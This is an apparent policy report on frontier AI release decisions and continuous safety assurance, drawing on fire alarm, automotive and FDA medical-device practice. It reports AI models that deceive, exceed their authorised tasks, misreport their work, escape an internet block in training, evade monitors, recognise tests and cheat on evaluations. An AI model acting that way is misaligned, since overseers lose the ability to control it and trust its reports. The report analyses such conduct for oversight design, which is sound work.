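Three days later, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the agent in question. It had planned to launch the model in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or reporting its work to users. Mint adds that OpenAI had to balance making the model more persistent on difficult tasks against preventing unauthorised actions.

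| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pauses some internal work on GPT-6 Astra | |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week training pause | |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest planned training run of this kind | |
| 1 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | |
| 20 September | Stops a training run after an agent reaches the internet | |
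| 22 September | Releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 25 September | Reports the incident, then pauses work with its most capable models | |
| 28 September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | Releases GPT-6.1 Sol | |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | |

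*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says OpenAI was releasing models at "breakneck speed" before it cancelled the model. The cancellation is good evidence that a developer facing close competition can refuse to release a flagship model. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

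The cancellation is weaker evidence that OpenAI would put safety first when the commercial cost is high. A model that exceeds its authority and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The company also had another model to sell, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released the day after the cancellation. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but that could help a small number of them build biological weapons.

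OpenAI's decision on the earlier GPT-6 Astra was closer to such a test. Before the release, Britain's AISI found that the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of test runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still released the model, though it is unclear whether it had the results before it decided. The result does not prove that the released product was unsafe, because AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation.

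OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after shelving its predecessor, which had been due in October. The cancellation delayed OpenAI's next flagship by 17 to 47 days, depending on the planned launch date, which is about as much as a four-week outside review might have. Cancelling the model may not have fixed every problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra still sometimes left known obstacles out of its reports.

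### Calls for the industry to slow down together

Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a common pace during the same month. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down, as Rai and the Free Press Journal also report.

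Amodei's proposal addresses the problem that a company that waits alone bears most of the resulting losses, but it would be hard to carry out. A developer outside the agreement would gain customers while the others waited, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. A government could solve both problems within its own market by requiring the same review time of every developer that sells there, but it could not make foreign developers wait before releasing in other markets.

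Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's cancellation two weeks later gave his argument some support. But leaving the decision to each company works only if every company with a dangerous model delays it, including those that would lose the most by delaying.

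President Trump opposed slowing down more generally. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The best argument for his position is that delays to American models could help Chinese companies. That argument is weaker against a four-week review, which would delay each release without necessarily slowing development of the next model.

The calls for restraint did not obviously slow releases that autumn. Anthropic's latest gap between top models was 15 days shorter than the one before, even as its chief executive argued that the industry should slow down. Fable 5.2 was an upgrade, though, so its release date is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's underlying research was moving.

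## Continuous assurance in agile and DevOps development

Software teams that update safety-critical products every few weeks cannot write a new safety case each time, so some keep a single safety case and revise only the parts that each change affects. This could save AI developers a lot of time and let assessors keep up with more releases while reading just as carefully. But the method depends on knowing what a change affects, which is usually possible for a fire alarm and much harder for a retrained AI model.

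Agile development means building software in short cycles, often of one to four weeks, and revising the plan after each. DevOps means combining the work of developing and running software, and automating tests and releases so that the team can update a live system often.

Agile and DevOps development both conflict with the traditional use of safety cases. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) explain in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that engineers traditionally write the case at the design stage, to establish enough confidence to approve the system for service. Engineers do not expect to update the argument often, and having to change it once the system is in use suggests that it was invalid from the start. A team that changes its product every two weeks needs a safety case it can update routinely.

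### One change, step by step

An imaginary company makes fire alarms and updates their software every two weeks. Its safety case has 80 items of evidence. An engineer proposes changing how the software filters smoke sensor readings so that the alarm sounds sooner.

The team starts with a change impact analysis to find which claims and evidence the change could invalidate. It follows recorded links from the filter's code to the related requirements, hazards and tests, and from there to the claims in the safety case. The links lead to 6 of the 80 items: four sets of automated tests, a hazard analysis and a report on a trial of false alarms. These support three claims: that the alarm sounds within ten seconds of smoke reaching a sensor, that steam does not set it off, and that one broken sensor cannot silence it. The other 74 concern things like the battery and the loudness of the siren.

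The team marks the six items and three claims as out of date, and its release software blocks the new version until someone clears every mark. Customers keep using the old version, which the old safety case still covers.

The automated tests run overnight. One fails because the faster filter wrongly classifies steam as smoke, so the engineer adjusts the filter and reruns the tests. A safety specialist updates the hazard analysis, and other staff repeat the false-alarm trial.

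A reviewer who did not work on the change then reads the three claims alongside the new evidence. The reviewer also checks the impact analysis, because if the team missed a link between the change and a piece of evidence, nobody will renew that evidence. For example, if the new filter uses more processing power, it might delay the signal to the siren, which would add a seventh item. Finally, a manager releases or rejects the new version, and the team records which version of the safety case covers which version of the software.

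Suppose each item takes half a working day to renew, and the impact analysis and the review take a day each. Updating six items then takes five working days, while renewing all 80 would take 40 days before anyone reviewed them. A two-week cycle has ten working days, enough to update at most 16 items, so if a change affects more than a fifth of the safety case, the update will take longer than the cycle.

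Engineers have traditionally done change impact analysis by hand, checking whether the evidence still supports each claim, whether the argument covers any new safety requirements, and whether its logic still holds (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014). Jaradat and Graydon's paper, *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposes a way to highlight some of the affected parts of a safety case automatically. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that finds the affected parts and recommends updates. Tools that follow recorded links are least useful when a change has an unexpected effect, because nobody will have recorded that link.

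### SafeScrum and the evidence for savings

Scrum is a popular agile method in which a team works in short periods called sprints. SafeScrum adapts it for safety-critical software and is designed to meet IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. According to *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019), SafeScrum teams plan and carry out safety work in each sprint. They keep links between requirements, code and tests, partly to analyse the impact of changes, and auditors check their work repeatedly.

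SafeScrum also involves the assessor during development. An assessor who sees the work every few weeks can object before the team has built much on top of a mistake, and has less to read at the end. Britain's nuclear regulators offer reactor vendors early advice for similar reasons. But an assessor who has accepted every stage may be reluctant to reject the finished product.

In *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane evaluate 50 agile practices and describe what teams would have to add or adapt to satisfy standards such as IEC 61508. They present the evidence in what they call an Agile Safety Case. Companies were using Scrum for safety-critical software well before that paper. *Scrum and IEC 60880* (2013) names two: Avinor, which runs Norwegian airports, and Autronica, which makes fire and gas detectors.

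There is much less evidence that these methods save time. *An Exploratory Study of Applying a Scrum Development Process for Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) describes S-Scrum, another adaptation of Scrum, in which the team repeats a hazard analysis in every sprint. The researchers tried it in a one-year student project building a smart home system, and also interviewed people in industry. A student project can show that S-Scrum is workable, but not how much time it would save a company.

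In a thesis at the University of Twente, van der Veen adapted SafeScrum for a very small medical software company, aiming to simplify its documents and tools while still complying with regulations. Van der Veen found the results promising for software in the lower risk classes but wanted more evidence. One very small company is a poor guide to a frontier developer with thousands of employees and a product in its highest risk class.

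*Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (2018), which surveys earlier research, lists many claimed benefits, including an earlier start on safety analysis, fewer risks to quality and lower costs. The argument for lower costs is that agile methods encourage simple designs, which are cheaper to develop and maintain. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much faster a team can update a safety case. The argument for using safety cases in general has a similar weakness. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified them with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments.

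### Monitoring a safety case after release

A safety case can go out of date even if nobody changes the system, because the system's surroundings change or one of the original assumptions was wrong. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases to deal with this. They use an example from aviation to describe a repeating cycle in which engineers identify the assumptions that most need watching, monitor them, analyse what the data mean for the argument, and respond by changing the system or its safety case.

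*Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* later combined this idea with modular safety cases, which divide a large argument into connected parts. Engineers using the combined approach can recheck design assumptions while the system is running. The modular structure should also make it easier to update one part without reopening the rest.

Engineers do this monitoring with safety performance indicators, which measure whether particular claims in a safety case are still true. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires these indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). The standard's publisher, UL, explains that it prescribes the topics a safety case must address but sets no pass or fail criteria for safety. A company using the standard therefore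 has to choose and justify its own limits.

Koopman (2021), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians. That claim depends on further claims that the vehicle detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it cannot. A company would learn about a problem sooner by measuring how often the vehicle detects a pedestrian late than by counting collisions.

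A single incident does not necessarily disprove a claim. Koopman discusses a safety case that allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. If a fleet has one such incident in its first 50 million kilometres, the claim could easily still be true, because a fleet with exactly the permitted rate would have at least one incident over that distance about 39% of the time. Three incidents would be strong evidence against the claim, because a fleet with the permitted rate would have three or more only about 1.4% of the time.

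Waiting for incidents takes too long when the software changes often. To show with 95% confidence that the incident rate is below one per 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without an incident. At 5 million kilometres a week, that would take 60 weeks. The company might release dozens of updates in that time, and after each one it would have to ask whether the earlier kilometres were still valid evidence. It therefore needs indicators that produce data faster, such as late detections, and a good reason to believe they predict collisions.

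Commercial tools for continuous assurance already exist. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) describes software from Edge Case Research that uses safety performance indicators to check whether a safety case's claims are still valid. Because the paper describes a vendor's product, it is weak evidence that the product makes vehicles safer.

### Software updates for cars

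A car company that sends updates over the internet can fix a fault across its fleet quickly. On 11 December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Waymo's software had wrongly predicted the path of the pickup, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. It filed a recall with the American regulator afterwards, in February. The regulator does not approve vehicle software in advance, so Waymo did not have to wait for permission.

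Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle rules have more control over software updates. According to *Managing Software Updates for Smart Lights* (Matha, 2026), UN Regulation 156 became mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. It applies even to the software that switches on a car's lamps.

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), a vehicle manufacturer needs a certificate for the system it uses to manage updates and, in effect, has a legal duty to carry out a change impact analysis for each one. It must record the update's purpose, the vehicle functions that might change, which of those have official approval, and whether they still meet the requirements. It must also consider whether its old test results still cover the modified vehicle.

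Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains in slides that if an update affects an existing approval, the manufacturer must get it extended or get a new one. Otherwise it can release the update without asking. The authority saves time by checking how the manufacturer makes these decisions instead of checking every update. This works only if the manufacturer is honest and careful about which updates matter, and companies can have strong reasons to make a change look small, as Boeing's handling of MCAS showed.

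On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted identical requirements for self-driving systems under two international agreements, one of which includes the United States and China. Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems and must monitor and report how their vehicles perform in use, according to UN News (2026). They must also produce a safety case. Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

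The United States still has to decide how much of this to adopt. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, each country in that agreement starts its own process to incorporate some or all of the requirements. A country that decides it cannot do so must give the UN forum its reasons.

The rules on updates may also change. In May 2026, a month before the vote, the working group's list of topics still included "system updates and thresholds" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The group has also requested authorisation to draft amendments to the new rules, according to a separate GlobalAutoRegs summary. Regulators had spent about five years on the drafts, so a government that wants similar rules for AI is unlikely to settle quickly which updates need a new assessment.

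### Applying the method to a frontier model

Safety researchers have also proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI. A developer that used one would have to decide what to monitor, which results should trigger an update, and whom to tell. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Claim in the safety case | What to monitor | What triggers an update | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, even with better tools | The best results anyone gets from it with new prompts and software | Results exceed the safety margin | The external evaluator and whoever approved the release |
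| Safeguards stop nearly all attempts at misuse | Jailbreaks that testers and users find | One jailbreak works on many dangerous requests | The safeguards team, and the regulator if there is no quick fix |
| Filters run on all conversations | The share of conversations that pass through a filter | Any conversation bypasses the filters | Operations staff immediately, then the assessor |
| Monitoring catches unauthorised actions | The share of staged violations it detects | Detection falls below an agreed level | The head of safety and the assessor |

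Companies could build on existing work. The European code of practice already requires signatories to list the conditions under which their safety justification would fail, and a developer could turn many of these into indicators. The code also requires developers to share an updated report with the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. In the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must prepare a new case once improvements to the model use up the safety margins.

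An indicator can be simple. With a daily count of unfiltered chats, Anthropic could have learned on the first day that its biological weapons filters were not running on its contractors' chats, if the count included those chats. Staff who forgot to filter them might also have forgotten to count them, so the count should start from an independent list of all the ways people can reach the model.

Developers that choose their own thresholds could set them too loosely, or change them after a bad result, if they are under pressure to keep a model on sale. An assessor could reduce this risk by agreeing on the thresholds with the developer beforehand and receiving the results directly.

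A more difficult problem is that a model, unlike a car, may change its behaviour when it detects monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some experiments. A steady indicator for such a model could mean that it is still behaving well or that it has learned what the monitor looks for.

Monitoring also cannot directly confirm a claim about very rare disasters. A year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a model meets the one-in-ten-million target in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Indicators can help check supporting claims, such as whether the safeguards still work, but the developer must also argue that those claims are enough to keep the risk that low.

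### The effect of retraining

The fire alarm team could leave 74 items alone because its software is built from separate modules that interact only in ways the engineers have specified, so changing the smoke filter does not change the siren. An AI model has no such reliable boundaries between its abilities. It uses the same network to discuss chemistry and write code, and further training can change numbers throughout that network. When researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code in 2025, the model also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

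A developer that retrains a model should therefore assume that any behaviour may have changed, and renew most of its behavioural evidence. Suppose its safety case also has 80 items, 56 of which describe how the model behaves. Renewing those at half a working day each takes 28 working days. Adding two days for impact analysis and review, as for the fire alarm, brings the total to 30 working days, or six weeks. That would fit within OpenAI's average release interval of 57 days, but it includes only one day for review. One day is far too short for an outside review of 56 new results, given that METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report took 29 days.

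Automation could help a lot with the testing. If computers could rerun and score 40 of the 56 items overnight, staff would have 16 left to do, and the same calculation would give ten working days. But this only helps if the old tests are still valid for the new model. Faster testing would not have helped Apollo Research assess Claude Opus 4.6, for example, because Apollo expected to learn little from its existing tests.

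After a little extra training, a developer could rerun a broad sample of tests first and repeat the others only if the sample showed a change, instead of renewing nearly everything. METR similarly used its conclusions about GPT-5 to reduce its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. Sampling is reasonable for minor risks. For the most dangerous capabilities, a sample might miss the one change that matters, so the developer should repeat all the tests of those capabilities every time.

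Many updates, such as tightening a filter or restricting who may use a model, do not involve retraining. Ordinary change impact analysis works much better for these updates than for retraining. A stricter filter, for example, affects the evidence about safeguards but not the tests of what the model can do without them. An assessor could approve some of these changes in advance, as medical device regulators do. Changing the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation is riskier because they can affect its answers on any topic.

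### Evidence that carries over

Some of the evidence describes the company more than the model, and much of this can survive retraining.

| Type of evidence | What can usually carry over | What the developer should recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Access controls, staff vetting, and results of practice attacks on the company's systems | Whether they are strong enough for a more capable and more valuable model |
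| Governance | Who can stop a release, how staff raise concerns, and how the company handles incidents | Whether staff followed the procedures for this model |
| Monitoring | Logging systems, alerts and staff response times | Whether the monitor still detects bad behaviour by the new model |
| Test methods | Test software, scoring rules and the reasons for each threshold | Whether the new model recognises the tests, cheats on them or reaches the top score |

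Security evidence is most reusable when it concerns human attackers. Someone trying to steal a model has to get past the same access controls whichever version the company is storing, though a better model may attract more skilled thieves. The evidence is less reusable when the threat is the model itself. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training. Proof that the block had stopped weaker models would not have shown that it could stop this one.

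The same incident produced monitoring evidence that would be useful for later models. The roughly two and a half hours between the alert and the end of the training run mostly reflect OpenAI's procedures, so they are relevant to the next model unless those procedures change. The 15 minutes before the alert are less reusable, because a model that is better at hiding its actions might not trigger an alert.

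The structure of the argument can carry over too, especially if the developer started from a template, but people still have to check that it suits the new model. In the 80-item example, 24 items do not describe the model's behaviour. If all 24 remained valid, the developer would avoid renewing 30% of its evidence, while the fire alarm company avoided renewing more than 90%.

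## Changes approved in advance for medical devices

The maker of an AI medical device in the United States can get approval for an update before building it. When it applies to sell the device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which lists the updates it expects to make and the tests each must pass. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without another review. This works well for software that does one measurable job, but it would cover few upgrades to a frontier model, because a new version may be able to do things the plan didn't list.

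The FDA usually reviews a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A significant change normally needs a new submission. The table gives the FDA's performance goals for 2023 to 2027, which exclude time spent waiting for the company to answer questions.

| Route to market | Type of device | Goal for the first decision | What a significant change needs without a plan |
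|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to a device already on sale | 90 days | A new 510(k) |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | 150 days | A 510(k) |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | 180 days, or 320 with an outside advisory panel | A supplement, often with a goal of 180 days |

Even the shortest of these, like HSE's 90 days for a modified oil platform, would not fit between frontier releases.

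The FDA proposed the plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law on 29 December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a device with premarket approval needs no supplement for a change consistent with its plan. A similar rule covers 510(k) devices, but the FDA can clear their plans only if the device is already safe and effective without the changes. A maker therefore can't get clearance by promising to fix a flaw later, as some North Sea operators did in the 1990s.

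### The three parts of a plan

The FDA set out the three parts a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It asks for the same parts in the current edition, from August 2025.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. It also states how often the device will be updated, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every customer will get the same version. The FDA recommends that makers include only a small number of specific changes that they can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

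The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers:

- where new data will come from, and how the maker will keep test data separate from training data;
- which parts of the model the maker may retrain, and what will trigger retraining;
- the tests, the statistical methods and the results an update must achieve;
- how the maker will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards.

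The FDA wants tests that compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. If an update fails these tests, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. The maker may repeat a test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, which leaves some room to explain away a bad result.

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change might affect another, and the effect of all the changes together. An engineer doing change impact analysis asks similar questions after someone proposes a change, but the maker has to answer them before the device goes on sale.

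The exemption applies only if the maker makes the change exactly as the plan specifies, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too, but the FDA then focuses on the new parts.

### Which changes a plan covers

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors the vital signs of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's.

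If the retrained model passes these tests, the maker updates the label, informs users and releases it. The FDA doesn't review it.

In a second version of the example, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the maker notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the maker needs a new submission, because the plan did not mention prediction or include a way to test it.

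The FDA's other examples draw the line in similar places.

| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Running on new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Using heat-sensing cameras, or selling a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different standard for deciding the right answer |
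| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The collapsed lung detector needs a review because it has a new purpose, even though it is as accurate as the approved feeding tube function and the maker trained it on the same images.

### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve is a product with a plan for changes approved in advance. It analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause, before resorting to a biopsy. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes its first update.

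Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it combines the two models' outputs. If any of these patient details are missing, the software uses version 1.

The maker tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Under the plan, version 2 would pass if the data ruled out a drop of more than 10 percentage points in either sensitivity or specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly identifies as disease-free).

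| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily. It identified three more patients with the disease and gave three fewer false positives, but these differences are too small to show that it is better.

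The test's 10-point margin was generous for a program with 41% sensitivity, since losing 10 points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find. The maker had also used the same 300 patients to validate version 1, so this was not a new independent test. The paper, which lists the maker among its authors' affiliations, argues that the plan got the update to patients much sooner, but it does not report how long that took.

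### How many devices have plans

Most AI devices don't have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. More than half of the 28 were radiology devices. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, May 2026) reported on a research letter that called the low use a "missed opportunity".

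A reliable current total is harder to find. A former FDA official earlier counted roughly three dozen authorisations with plans in the agency's public databases, according to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices of all kinds by June 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service figure quoted by IntuitionLabs.

Citeline also notes that outsiders can't easily tell whether the plans save as much time as companies hoped. The FDA recommends that each device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests and the results required. But fewer than half of the summaries for the 168 devices reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in the studies, so readers often couldn't check whether a device had been tested on people like its future users.

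### Criticisms of the scheme

A plan can include only the changes its maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European Union proposal to adopt similar plans, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict what they will want to change. This may help explain why the plans are little used in America. A plan also takes work to write and defend, and the maker may never use it.

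The EU's AI Act already exempts changes to a high-risk AI system from a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance and had them assessed with the original system. But the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A vague description could therefore exempt changes that nobody properly assessed.

Small losses can also add up over several updates. Suppose each new version of a program like Fibresolve is 4 points less sensitive than the last. Each could pass a test with a 10-point margin, but after three updates sensitivity would fall from 41% to 29%. Statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) warned that some simple rules for approving successive updates give no guarantee about the error rate, and that the FDA's original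 proposal lacked specific requirements to prevent this.

The FDA's later advice to test against the original version as well as the latest one should help. A fixed minimum should help too, such as the requirement in Fibresolve's plan that sensitivity be above 30%. Similarly, when another company seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, the U.S. Code requires the company to use the version from before any planned changes.

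More advanced statistical methods may not solve the problem. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) discusses methods whose guarantees become too loose to be useful over realistic periods. These guarantees also limit errors only relative to the best available series of updates, which could itself be poor.

*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) reports that other critics, including Babic and Gerke, have raised serious objections to the framework. Gerke and colleagues argued in 2020 that regulators should consider the whole system around the software, including the people who use it. For example, a test on stored scans cannot show whether doctors will trust an updated program too much.

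### Applying the scheme to a general-purpose model

Fibresolve's maker added a new model and new inputs without another FDA review. It could do this because the program still gave one yes-or-no answer about one disease, which the maker could check against known diagnoses. Frontier models answer many kinds of questions, and their developers have far fewer known answers to check them against.

A narrow use limits the harm from an unexpected ability. If retraining had also taught Fibresolve to recognise tumours, nobody could have used that ability, because the program reports on only one disease. With most devices, the FDA can wait to review a new function until the maker wants to offer it. Chatbot users can use any ability the model has, whether or not the developer advertises it, and some will look for dangerous ones.

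Performance limits are also harder to set for frontier models. Doctors had tissue samples from 94.7% of the patients in the Fibresolve test, so the maker could count the program's mistakes with some confidence. If a plan for a frontier model allowed any update with a time horizon below 24 hours, it would be unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol qualified, because METR's estimates fell on both sides of that limit, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

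A similar plan for a frontier model would need upper limits on performance as well as lower ones. A medical device is usually safer when it gets better at its job, but a model that gets better at finding software flaws becomes more useful to attackers as well as customers. The upgrades that a developer most wanted to sell would often exceed the upper limits.

Having a known version to compare against is the easiest condition to meet, because a developer can keep the old model and run both versions through the same tests. But the tests detect only the differences they were designed to detect, and the new model may recognise that it is being tested. Regulators could still adopt the FDA's practice of comparing each version with the original, which would close the gap in the European code's rule for similarly safe models.

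The FDA has encountered some of these problems with medical devices built on generative AI, and on 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to regulate them. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), these devices are harder to confine to an intended use because they accept open-ended questions and can change when someone alters the underlying model or its instructions. Many makers also build on another company's model and know little about how it was trained.

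Nobody can test every possible question, so the FDA is considering assessing generative AI-enabled devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages: general tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then evidence from real or realistic clinical work. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's discussion paper is not even draft guidance.

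A plan could still save time on changes that leave a frontier model's abilities alone. The table gives illustrative judgements.

| Change | Could an assessor approve it in advance? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Making a misuse filter stricter | Yes | It blocks at least as many dangerous requests as before |
| Extending the filter to more languages | Yes | It meets the same standard in each language |
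| Compressing the model so that it costs less to run | Probably | The developer repeats all the tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards |
| Training the same base model further | Rarely | Results stay below fixed limits, and an outside tester finds no important new ability |
| Releasing a model with a new base | No | It needs a new review |

Most of the releases that set the pace in 2026 would fall into the last two rows. Advance approval would save time mainly on the many smaller changes between these releases, so assessors could spend more of their time on new models.

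A plan for a frontier model would also need an initial approval to build on. The FDA authorises a plan together with a device it has reviewed, but neither the EU nor the United States has an equivalent approval for frontier models. A developer and an outside assessor could agree on a plan voluntarily, but the assessor could not take a model off the market if the developer ignored the plan.

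## Templates and evaluation plans agreed before a model is finished

A developer and its assessor can agree on most of a safety case while the model is still training. They can settle which kinds of harm to examine, how the argument will work, which tests will support it and what score counts as a pass. Only the final tests and the review of their results require the finished model. Agreeing early saves the most time when a model is too weak to be dangerous, but the top models of 2026 are no longer weak in cybersecurity.

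Medical device plans let a maker skip later reviews. An evaluation plan keeps the review but moves much of the preparation earlier.

### What to agree on early

Suppose a model could help an amateur break into a water company's control system. Before the model exists, the developer and the assessor can describe that attack in detail and decide what evidence would show that the model cannot help with it. They can also write the tests, measure how well people do on them without AI, and set a pass mark.

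It is better to set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because a developer with a launch date has a strong reason to explain away a bad score. If Anthropic and METR had agreed beforehand on how to treat worrying answers in the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, they would have had less to argue about afterwards.

The two sides can also settle the terms of access, such as which checkpoints the testers will receive, whether they can read the model's reasoning, and what they may publish. Negotiating these terms can take weeks.

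The plan should also set out what happens if the model fails a test. For example, it could give the developer one chance to show that the test was faulty. If the developer couldn't show this, it would have to add safeguards and repeat the test, or release the model only to approved users. The plan should name the person who makes that decision.

Testers also need some unscheduled time to investigate results the plan didn't anticipate. A strict list of agreed tests might have left Andon Labs no time to look into Opus 4.6's price-fixing.

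### The cyber inability template

A safety case template is a reusable argument structure with blanks for the evidence on a particular system. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives one for an inability argument about cyberattacks, which has to hold even without safeguards.

The top claim in the template by Goemans and colleagues is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. The claim includes no number, unlike the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, because Goemans and colleagues thought nobody could yet measure such a risk reliably. The developer divides the claim into risk areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The developer then has to argue that the list is complete and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

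The cyber part of the template separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Developers can list the familiar kinds and test for them. For attacks nobody has thought of yet, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

For the familiar attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI model helps a technical person with no security training to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure at the level of an apprentice security professional. The developer must test at least the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

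Nobody can safely test a model by having it attack a real power station, so the developer uses "capture the flag" challenges as proxy tasks, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. A computer can score these because the model either finds the text or does not. The pass mark depends on how well people with different levels of skill do on the same tasks.

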